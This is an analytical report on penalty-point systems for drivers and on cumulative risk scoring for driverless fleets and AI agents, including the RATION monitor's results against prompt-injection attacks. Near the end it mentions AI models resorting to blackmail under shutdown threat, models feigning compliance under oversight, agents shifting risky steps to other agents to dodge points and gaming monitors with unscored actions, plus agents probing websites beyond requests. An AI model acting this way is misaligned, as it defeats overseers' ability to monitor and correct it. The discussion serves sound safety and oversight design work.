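The true figure is unknown, because nobody counted the offences that went undetected. The number of radars grew, but the share of offences caught may not have grown equally fast, especially if traffic also increased. Safer cars and roads could have reduced accidents without any change in driving. Still, an official who looked only at convictions would have seen little of the improvement in safety.

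New detection equipment usually targets particular offences, so it can change which drivers look most dangerous as well as raise point totals. A speed camera adds points for speeding but not for following too closely, even though Californian drivers cited for following too closely went on to have more crashes than most. An even rise in detection across all offences would leave the ranking of drivers about the same.

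Totals can also fall for unclear reasons. *Is it fewer police or safer cars?*, a June 2026 article by Jervis, reports that endorsements for unroadworthy vehicles in Britain fell by 23 per cent in a year. The fall is consistent with owners looking after their cars better or with fewer officers checking them.

### Higher thresholds

A government can offset inflation by raising the threshold. Quebec raised its threshold from 12 points to 15 in January 1990, so a driver needed about six convictions in two years to lose the licence, instead of five. Radar use was growing at the time, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other.

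This made little difference for an average driver. If offences are independent, the chance of having enough convictions to be suspended in a given two years fell from about 28 in a million to 1.5 in a million. For a driver convicted twice a year on average, it fell from 37 per cent to 21 per cent. Nearly all the suspensions that a higher threshold prevents are therefore of frequent offenders, unless detection has also risen.

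Where detection has risen, a higher threshold can make the system more accurate, because luck matters less when more offences are on record. In the earlier illustration, the normal driver has 0.15 convictions a year and the reckless driver has 2. If three convictions in two years bring a ban, the normal driver has a chance of about 36 in 10,000 of reaching the threshold in any two years, and the reckless driver has a 76 per cent chance. If the police then catch twice as many offences and the threshold rises to six convictions, the normal driver's chance falls to about 0.4 in 10,000 and the reckless driver's rises to 81 per cent.

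Brazil made a much larger change. Law 14.071 of October 2020, in force since April 2021, replaced a single limit of 20 points in 12 months with three limits. Drivers lose their licence at 40 points if none of their offences was in the most serious category, at 30 if one was, and at 20 if two or more were. Professional drivers have a limit of 40 in every case. A driver who commits only offences in the second most serious category, which carry 5 points each, now loses the licence at the eighth offence in 12 months instead of the fourth.

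Under the Brazilian rule, suspension no longer depends on the point total alone. Two drivers with 25 points can have different outcomes because they committed different offences. This protects drivers who accumulate lesser offences without relaxing the limit for those who repeatedly commit the worst ones, but drivers now need to know more than their total to tell how close they are to suspension.

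In 2011 France shortened its recovery periods, lowering $L$, instead of raising the threshold. Shorter periods help drivers who stop offending, whereas a higher threshold also helps those who continue.

### Points that officers and prosecutors withhold

Police officers decide whether to write a ticket and sometimes what to put on it. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) examines speeding tickets issued by the Florida Highway Patrol. An unusually large number were for exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below the speed at which the fine jumps, a pattern economists call bunching.

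Drivers are unlikely to hit that speed so precisely, and some officers hardly ever recorded it while others did so often. Many officers probably wrote down a lower speed as a favour. Florida gives 3 points for speeding by up to 15 mph and 4 points above that, so someone stopped at 20 mph over the limit could save a point as well as money.

White drivers were more likely to get the discount than minority drivers, and Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. Two people who drove equally fast could therefore end up with different records because of their race. Goncalves and Mello later found in *Police Discretion and Public Safety* (2023) that harsher tickets reduced drivers' later offences and crashes, so the discounts probably made the roads somewhat less safe.

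Officers may become more lenient when points carry heavier consequences for drivers. Pinquet and colleagues suspected this happened in Quebec after 1992 but did not measure it. If a legislature doubles the points for an offence and officers respond by letting half the offenders off with a warning, the average number of points per offender stays the same, but the points fall on half as many people, and the officers decide which ones.

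American prosecutors can reduce a driver's points by accepting a guilty plea to a lesser offence. A speeding driver may plead guilty to a parking or equipment violation that carries no points, and the record then shows something the driver may never have done. But federal rules bar states from keeping commercial licence holders' convictions off the record by deferring judgment or sending the drivers to a diversion programme.

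### British drivers who keep their licences past 12 points

In Britain, courts can also leave a driver's points in place but decide against the usual ban at 12 points if it would cause "exceptional hardship". Two parliamentary answers, both titled *Driving*, put the number of drivers with 12 points or more who were still entitled to drive, and whom no court had disqualified, at 10,384 on 30 August 2025 (Lightwood, 2025) and 10,822 on 13 February 2026 (Greenwood, 2026).

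Older counts are similar but not strictly comparable. Cycling UK's *Why should more drivers who cause danger be banned?* gives 10,664 for March 2018 and notes that some of those drivers might already have served a ban or might not yet have appeared in court. DVLA's *Total number of driving licences with and without penalty points* confirms that a driver banned for a single serious offence can get the licence back while still having many valid points.

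Courts ban most drivers who reach the threshold. They imposed 42,367 such bans in 2022, 39,586 in 2023 and 41,020 in 2024, according to Lightwood. These yearly totals are hard to compare with the number of exempt drivers, which counts everyone who holds an exemption on a given day.

Cycling UK's *"Exceptional Hardship" loophole lets one in five drivers escape ban* estimates that almost one in five drivers facing a ban avoid it. The charity compared an average of 8,358 exemptions a year from 2011 to 2020 with an average of 35,569 bans a year in England from 2017 to 2021. The averages cover different years, so the result is approximate.

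Recent figures suggest something similar. If exempt drivers stay at 12 points or more for one to two years before their oldest points stop counting, a standing total of 10,822 implies about 5,400 to 10,800 new exemptions a year. Added to the 41,020 bans in 2024, these would make up 12 to 21 per cent of the drivers who reach the threshold. The true share would be lower if many of the 10,822 were still waiting for a court decision.

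An exemption is often humane, since a ban can also harm innocent people, such as a disabled relative who depends on the driver. But it weakens incapacitation, because the drivers with the strongest case for needing a car are often those who drive most, so courts may be exempting the people with the most chances to crash. It also weakens deterrence, because a driver who expects to win an exemption has less to fear from reaching the threshold.

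The Sentencing Council for England and Wales has since told courts that losing a job should not automatically count as exceptional hardship. Auto Express reported this guidance and gave an undated count of 8,800 drivers with 12 points or more. The Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 also prevents drivers from relying on the same circumstances again within three years.

It is hard to judge whether courts apply these rules consistently. In a second answer in March 2026, Greenwood wrote that neither the transport department nor the DVLA, the licensing agency, holds records of the reasons drivers gave. Comparing crashes among exempt and banned drivers would be useful, but the comparison would need to account for those reasons, because they affect how much people drive.

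### Points on someone else's record

Transferring points changes only whose record shows the offence. It does not change how people drive, as the offsetting behaviour that Benedettini and Nicita suspected in Italy would. Transfer is possible mainly when a camera photographs a car and the authority has to ask the owner who was driving.

In the economic model, the loss from one more offence, $\Delta_n$, grows with the driver's total $n$. A driver close to suspension would therefore pay more to avoid points than someone with a clean record would want for taking them. If each faces a fine $F$ with probability $q$, the trade still benefits the pair when

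$$\Delta_n - \Delta_0 > 2qF .$$

Suppose the difference on the left is worth €600 and each fine would be €30,000. The trade is worthwhile if the chance of being fined is below 1 per cent.

Until recently, German law barely restricted the transfer of points to another person. Damm, who heads the KBA, which keeps the German register, wrote in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026) that nothing prohibited having one's points secretly entered against another person, or finding someone willing to take them. Britain already treated this as a crime. In 2013, a court jailed the former cabinet minister Chris Huhne and his former wife Vicky Pryce for eight months each because she had accepted points for his speeding ten years earlier.

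On 26 March 2026, the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed a ban on trying to deceive an authority about who committed a regulatory offence that carries points (Bundestag, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The ban also covers people who offer to do this and intermediaries who put the parties in touch. The maximum fine is €30,000. The ban took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Burhoff's *BVerfG II* (2026).

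The government originally wanted to fine only commercial traders. The Bundestag's transport committee extended the fines to family and friends in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026), because practitioners believed, from impression rather than a count, that a considerable share of false namings were private. Damm told the committee that some people in the register stood out for their very high totals, which could be a sign of trading, but gave no number.

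Witnesses also disagreed about enforcement. Damm thought commercial trading was easier to prove than private favours, while Marco Schäler of the police union DPolG thought private favours were easier to prove. The committee kept a single maximum fine and left authorities to set lower amounts for less serious cases. Bundesrat (2025), the opinion of the chamber that represents the German states, had proposed separate maximums of €5,000 for ordinary cases and €30,000 for commercial ones.

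As the inequality shows, the size of the fine matters less if hardly anyone is caught. Bundesvereinigung der kommunalen Spitzenverbände (2026), which speaks for local authorities, warned that officials typically do not compare the photograph with the person who accepts the blame. GdP (2026), another police union, expected the offers to move to websites hosted abroad. The new law does give authorities more time to pursue ordinary traffic offences, now six months, which makes it harder to protect the real driver by naming a false one until the deadline has passed.

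A driver has challenged the fines in Germany's Constitutional Court. The complaint argued that private favours should not face the same penalty as commercial trading, that people who help relatives should be exempt, and that the range of fines was too vague. On 16 September 2026 the court declined to hear the case because the complaint did not give adequate reasons, as Burhoff explains. ntv's *Urteil* (2026) calls this a judgment in its headline, but the court did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. The ban remains in force and is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

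Drivers of company cars can also avoid points, because a company has no driving licence to lose. A British company that fails to say who was driving can only be fined, while a private owner would get points. France has required employers to name the driver since January 2017, with a fixed fine of €675 if they don't. An employer can still keep the points off everyone's record by paying the fine.

### Driving without a licence and leaving the scene

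Some drivers escape the system by driving without a licence. A fifth of those who answered the New Drivers Act survey admitted doing so. In the United States, *Unlicensed to Kill* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2011) found that about 18 per cent of fatal crashes from 2007 to 2009 involved a driver without a valid licence. These drivers include people who never had a licence, so the figure does not measure how many suspended drivers keep driving.

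A driver without a valid licence has more reason than others to leave the scene of a crash. The best evidence for this comes from a Californian law that let unauthorised immigrants obtain licences from January 2015. *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* (Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence, 2017) compared counties where many people gained licences with counties where few did. Hit-and-run crashes fell by an estimated 7 to 10 per cent, while total and fatal crashes did not change. Drivers seem to have driven much as before but stayed at the scene more often.

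Most of these drivers had been unlicensed because of their immigration status, and some may have fled for fear of deportation, so the estimate doesn't directly apply to people suspended for points, though it makes the same side effect plausible for them.

Drivers who still have a licence but are close to the threshold may also be tempted to flee after an accident. Britain gives 5 to 10 points for failing to stop, which is a substantial extra penalty for a driver with no points. But a driver with 9 points would reach the 12-point threshold with a minor 3-point offence, so the extra points add nothing to the immediate threat of a ban. The points system therefore deters fleeing least among the drivers who have most to gain from it, although they still risk prison.

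### The same distortions in an agent's total

A more sensitive monitor would raise an AI agent's point total without any change in its conduct, just as new radars did for drivers in Quebec. Unlike a licensing authority, the operator can run the old and new monitors on the same stored logs and adjust the threshold by the difference. It would also need to record any threshold that rises during a task, since the same total would then mean something different at the end than at the start. Transfer could be a bigger problem for agents than for drivers. If an agent passes a risky step to a second agent, the points may move to the second agent's account, or go unrecorded if nobody monitors it. The first agent would then look safe even though the same action took place. Charging the points to the task as well as to the agent that carries out the step would keep them visible, if both agents' actions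 are linked to that task.

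## Software under cumulative scoring: driverless cars and AI agents

Traffic law already has to deal with software drivers. When a driverless car breaks a rule, there is no human driver whose licence could receive points. California and Britain both hold a company responsible instead, but neither counts points against that company.

### Who answers for a driverless car

Since 1 July 2026, police in California who see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the notice goes to the company that makes the self-driving technology. The officer leaves it with the registration papers in the car, hands it to a company representative at the scene or sends it to the company. The company then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV,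 or 24 hours if the officer has asked for a priority review because the car seemed to endanger people. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, says that the rules set no penalty when police issue a notice for a driverless car's violation, and that it is unclear what the DMV will do when it receives one. A human driver would get a fine, and a suspension after enough violations. Police also don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV relies on companies to report their own violations. Unless that changes, a count of these notices would be a poor basis for points.

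The DMV can now respond to problems in steps, although no cumulative total triggers those steps. Until April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. In August 2023, robotaxis run by Cruise blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

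The new powers include limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also restrict operating hours or require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. This is closer to redemption than to expiry, because the company has to show a change. Newcomers also face a kind of probation, measured in miles instead of years. They must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing, or 500,000 for heavy trucks.

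California uses points in regulating driverless cars, but only for people. Test drivers may have no more than one point on their licence. Remote drivers, who control a car from elsewhere, may have none, and the company must remove them from the job immediately if they get one.

Britain also holds companies responsible for the software. Its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024. According to the law firm CMS's guide for the car industry, also titled *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the driver is immune from criminal liability for how the car drives while its automated features are on. Each authorised vehicle must instead have an "authorised self-driving entity", one of the new bodies the Act makes responsible.

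Parliament empowered the Secretary of State to send such a body a compliance notice if it fails to meet a requirement. According to CMS, the minister can also order redress for road users who suffer loss, damage or even "annoyance" as a result. The minister can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, with a faster procedure for urgent suspensions. The official text marks the chapter on compliance notices as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles and sanctions systems* explains that the research company Ipsos studied how regulators in other industries apply sanctions, to help the government decide how to use its own.

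Neither government could simply apply a driver's points limit to a company. The robotaxi company Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, or about 22 million a year. If it collected convictions at the same rate per mile as an average Quebec driver, assumed to cover 12,000 miles a year, it would take about five days to reach California's limit of 4 points in a year.

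### Why one fault concerns the whole fleet

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. On 5 November, three of them had driven into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV's reason was "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

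The ban also covered cars that had never entered a construction zone. The cars in a fleet share software, so a mistake by one is evidence of how the rest would behave in the same situation. It would be unfair to ban a thousand people from freeways because three of them drove into a road closure, since one person's driving is little evidence of how the others would drive.

Adding up the cars' records can reveal a fault that no single record would. Suppose a fault makes a car enter a closed lane once every 2 million miles. A car that drives 50,000 miles a year would do this about once in 40 years, so its record would nearly always look clean. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would do it about 25 times a year.

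Shared faults can also affect many cars at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on a given day. If the cars fail independently, about one stops each day, and more than five stop on the same day only about once in 1,700 days. If they all fail under the same conditions, the whole fleet stops about once in 1,000 days and no cars stop on the other days. Both cases average one stopped car a day, so an average points rate would not show the difference.

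Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The DMV now requires companies to report whether a stoppage involved several of their cars at once.

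A software update can correct every car in a fleet, whereas a course for drivers corrects only those who take it. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The company corrected the code, and the federal safety regulator accepted this as a sufficient remedy for the three affected cars.

Waymo's experience shows why regulators should test such a fix before they rely on it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 because of a recall over construction zones. In June Waymo told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later that year, and the incursions happened again. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond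 to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Copies of an AI agent can share faults in the same way. If 100 copies each have a budget of 10 risk points, together they can take actions worth 1,000 points without any copy exceeding its limit. A combined total for all the copies would expose a common fault much sooner. But if the fault lies in one customer's instructions or tools, a combined total could restrict copies that do not have it.

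### How RATION sets its limits

Researchers have so far mostly scored agents one at a time. RATION, which Du and colleagues published in October 2026, is the closest thing to a tested risk-point budget. It sets limits for each task in two ways, from the user's request and from past runs of similar tasks.

Before a task begins, a language model reads the request and extracts explicit limits. A user might name the only person who may receive an email, cap each transfer at $200, or allow at most three emails in total. The model also assigns the task to a category, such as scheduling or payments. RATION then allows only the tools that agents used in harmless past runs in that category. The category also sets the thresholds for RATION's separate counts of tool calls, calls with lasting or outside effects, and tokens.

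During the task, the monitor checks each call with a fixed program rather than a language model. It blocks any call that would break an explicit limit or use a tool outside the permitted list, and notifies the agent of the rule involved. For a running total, it only prompts the agent to reconsider. Blocked or held calls don't count towards the totals, but tokens always do.

The three totals stay separate, so nobody has to decide how many tokens are as risky as one payment. But an agent can come close to all three thresholds without triggering any of them, even if that combination is unusual.

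Because each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, up to about 5 per cent of similar runs should exceed it. With three totals, the monitor could interrupt up to 15 per cent of harmless runs at least once. That would be a lot if each interruption ended the task, but the agent can go ahead after reconsidering. For categories with fewer than 20 past runs, the threshold is the highest total among those runs.

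The thresholds work as checkpoints, not caps. Each intervention raises the threshold by half, so a threshold that starts at $T_0$ reaches

$$T_k = 1.5^k \, T_0$$

after $k$ interventions. If the agent proposes the same call again, the higher threshold will normally let it through. With a starting threshold of 20 calls, an agent that insisted every time could make 1,000 calls after only ten interruptions. Only the explicit limits set a firm maximum.

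RATION keeps no total after a task ends, so nothing expires or decays. A driver under the same system would start every journey with a clean licence. An attacker who got the agent to send one unwanted email in each of 100 tasks might therefore never push it past a threshold.

### What the running totals added

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks in which attackers planted instructions in the material the agent read. The hardest set, DTap, covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks devised by another AI agent. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task, without any defence and then with RATION.

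| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION made agents much safer while interfering little with their work. None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both a lower attack success rate and a higher task completion rate under attack. One defence that restricted tools more tightly cut attack success on DTap to 11.2 per cent, but the agent completed only 27.3 per cent of tasks under attack.

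On DTap, attack success fell from 40.6 to 4.0 per cent in customer service, but only from 48.5 to 39.4 per cent in medicine and from 69.7 to 35.3 per cent in coding. Du and colleagues note that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives the monitor less to check, which may explain the coding result.

Results on the other three benchmarks may overstate how well RATION works, because Du and colleagues ran them with GPT-4.1, an older model, partly to ensure enough attacks succeeded. The past runs also came from the same benchmarks, so they closely resembled the test tasks. When they used runs of invented requests instead, attacks remained about as rare, but on ASB the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 80 to 48 per cent. A company without records of similar work could therefore find the limits much more disruptive.

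These figures are for all of RATION's limits together. To separate their effects, Du and colleagues added one kind of limit at a time and repeated the tests on AgentDyn and on the telecom tasks in DTap.

| Limits in force | Telecom: attacks that succeeded | Telecom: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
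| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| + explicit limits on totals | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| + thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Ordinary limits on single actions accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. In the telecom tasks, explicit limits on totals cut attack success by only 2.5 percentage points, and the thresholds from past runs did not reduce it. On AgentDyn, these two kinds of cumulative limit cut it by 13.3 and 4.5 points, together about a third of the total reduction.

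Adding the thresholds also lowered the share of AgentDyn tasks completed under attack by 6.3 percentage points, from 63.6 per cent. The drop is probably not due to chance, because the complete system averaged only 58.5 per cent over five repeat runs.

The thresholds came last in the order of tests, so they could stop only attacks that had passed every other check. They might have stopped many more if they had come first. But an operator who already limits recipients, amounts and tools should still expect a cumulative threshold to add between nothing and a few percentage points against attacks like these. The telecom tasks are only one of DTap's 14 fields, and RATION did unusually well in it.

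Du and colleagues also tried setting the thresholds at the 80th percentile and the maximum of past runs instead of the 95th percentile, and attack success changed by no more than 0.4 points. This suggests that on AgentDyn, where the thresholds did help, the attacks they stopped went far beyond normal activity.

Cumulative limits might be more useful against agents that overstep without any attacker. Du and colleagues tested two such situations, a missing web page and a server that refused further requests. Without a defence, the agent behaved unsafely in 83.3 per cent of the missing-page runs, mostly by probing parts of a website that the user had not asked about, and in 11.1 per cent of the refused-request runs. RATION prevented all of this behaviour. Running totals seem well suited to the problem because each attempt to find another page looks reasonable on its own, but a long series of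 them does not. However, Du and colleagues used only 30 tasks and did not test the cumulative limits separately, so the explicit limits or the list of permitted tools may explain the result.

### Other ways of scoring agents

RATION counts events and does not estimate how bad each one is. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, do the opposite and give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and human oversight, in each context where they apply. People can revise the ratings. The score is a weighted average,

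$$\gamma = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d u_d \sum_c p_{c|d}\, s_{c,d}}{\sum_d u_d} ,$$

where $s_{c,d}$ is the rating on dimension $d$ in context $c$, $p_{c|d}$ is the weight of that context within the dimension, and $u_d$ is the weight of the dimension. In the sample scheme that Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, the system approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards from 30 to 60 and refers anything higher to a person.

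An average can hide a serious risk among harmless dimensions. Suppose an action scores 0.9 for privacy, which has a weight of 2, and 0.3 for oversight, which has a weight of 1. Its total score is 70, so it needs a person's approval. If someone adds three more dimensions, each with a weight of 1 and a score of zero, the total falls to 35 and the action no longer needs approval, although it is just as dangerous. AURA partly addresses this by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread, so that a reviewer can look at the outliers.

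AURA scores each action separately, so its sample scheme would approve any number of actions that score 25. Ordinary access control has the same gap. AURA stores past actions and their scores, but it uses them to score similar actions consistently and to save computing. It could supply the graded weights that RATION lacks if another system kept the running total. However, Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models can respond differently to statements that mean the same thing, so an agent's points might depend partly on how somebody described its action. They have built AURA as a web interface and a Python package, but its cut-offs are examples, not values fitted to records of harm.

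Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system called RiskGate that estimates risk from an agent's recent pattern of behaviour. It allows an action only if

$$S(x) \ge U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $S$ is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. $U$ measures how far its behaviour has drifted from normal, $SB$ measures unequal treatment of different groups of people, and $RG$ measures risks that appear only in a sequence of actions. For example, one transfer of $4,800 may be normal, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit.

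RiskGate measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. If 10 per cent of an agent's actions normally change data and the share rises to 30 per cent, the divergence is 0.15. If the share falls to 2 per cent instead, the divergence is 0.05, even though the agent has probably become safer. A drift score therefore shows that behaviour has changed, but another measure is needed to judge whether the change is dangerous.

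Of these proposals, RiskGate comes closest to a score that fades. It measures drift over a sliding window of recent actions, so old behaviour eventually stops counting, as under a rolling window for points. It also gives older observations less weight when it learns its thresholds, which is a form of decay. But its automatic controls can only tighten restrictions or stop the agent. Marín and Chaudhary chose this to prevent an attacker from tricking the system into relaxing restrictions.

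This makes RiskGate stricter than RATION, whose thresholds rise whenever the agent exceeds them. It also brings back the problem of points that never expire, since occasional false alarms would eventually restrict even a careful agent unless a person intervened. Marín and Chaudhary have written the software and traced two attacks through it on paper, but leave measuring its performance to later work.

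*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) scores each agent when a financial company registers it. The score combines the harm a mistake could do (1 to 10), the agent's freedom from human oversight (1 to 5) and the severity of its tools. It works more like a licence class than a points total, because it depends on what the agent is allowed to do rather than its past conduct. The paper caps the tools' contribution so that an agent with dozens of harmless tools does not look more dangerous than one that can trade shares.

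To account for failures that spread between agents, the system also penalises every agent that depends, directly or through others, on one that fails a test. In a simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. This confirms that the rule works as designed, but it does not show that real failures would spread in the same way.

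The simulation also shows that a badly calculated threshold can easily produce false alarms. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold for changes in an agent's reasoning by comparing two halves of its past records, a common method, the system flagged roughly 90 per cent of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally. A mismatch in sample sizes caused these false alarms, which disappeared when they calculated the threshold in the same way as the later measurements.

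### Whether sanctions deter agents

Du and colleagues assume that consequences do not deter agents, but they do not test this.

An agent's model normally stays the same during a task, so a sanction can affect the agent only if it learns about the sanction and changes its plan, which is how deterrence works on a driver. During training, developers change the model itself to make it less likely to do whatever they penalise, and this works even if the agent doesn't foresee the penalty.

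RATION's results show that a warning during a task can change what an agent does. Its behavioural thresholds do not forbid any action, but adding them cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDyn from 5.9 to 1.4 per cent. In many of the prevented attacks, the agent presumably dropped the planted instruction when the monitor prompted it to reconsider. This looks more like correction than deterrence, since the agent would have lost nothing by going ahead.

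Even without fear, an agent that aims to finish its work has a reason to avoid unnecessary risks if running out of points would stop it. But this works only while points are scarce. An agent with 20 points left that needs 5 to finish can spend the other 15 on risky shortcuts and still finish, much as Italian drivers could spend their spare points on speeding. If the total of points used resets to zero for the next task, the agent has no reason to save points for later.

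Satta Chiris and Mishra cite tests by the AI company Anthropic in which leading models resorted to blackmail and espionage when threatened with shutdown or replacement. The threatened consequences apparently affected the models' behaviour without improving it, which counts against a strict reading of Du and colleagues' premise.

Those tests suggest that an agent that expects to be suspended may try to prevent it, much as a driver near the threshold has a reason to flee after an accident. An operator would therefore need to keep the monitor and its records out of the agent's reach. The tests do not show whether a penalty for risky actions would make an agent more careful.

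Sanctions may still deter the companies that run the software, because a company can foresee a sanction and change its software, whether or not the software responds to threats. After California's order, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the state's DMV has no authority, and said that it wanted to evaluate its performance. Waymo may have feared similar orders elsewhere, bad publicity or another accident, so this one case cannot show which consequence mattered.

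Penalties in training can change behaviour more directly, but not always in the way developers intend. Satta Chiris and Mishra also cite research showing that models can appear to comply during oversight while covertly keeping other aims.

An agent trained to keep its points low could learn to avoid the actions that the monitor scores and take equally risky unscored ones instead, like a driver who slows down only for radar. Its total would then fall without the agent becoming safer, and the operator could no longer rely on the total to measure risk.
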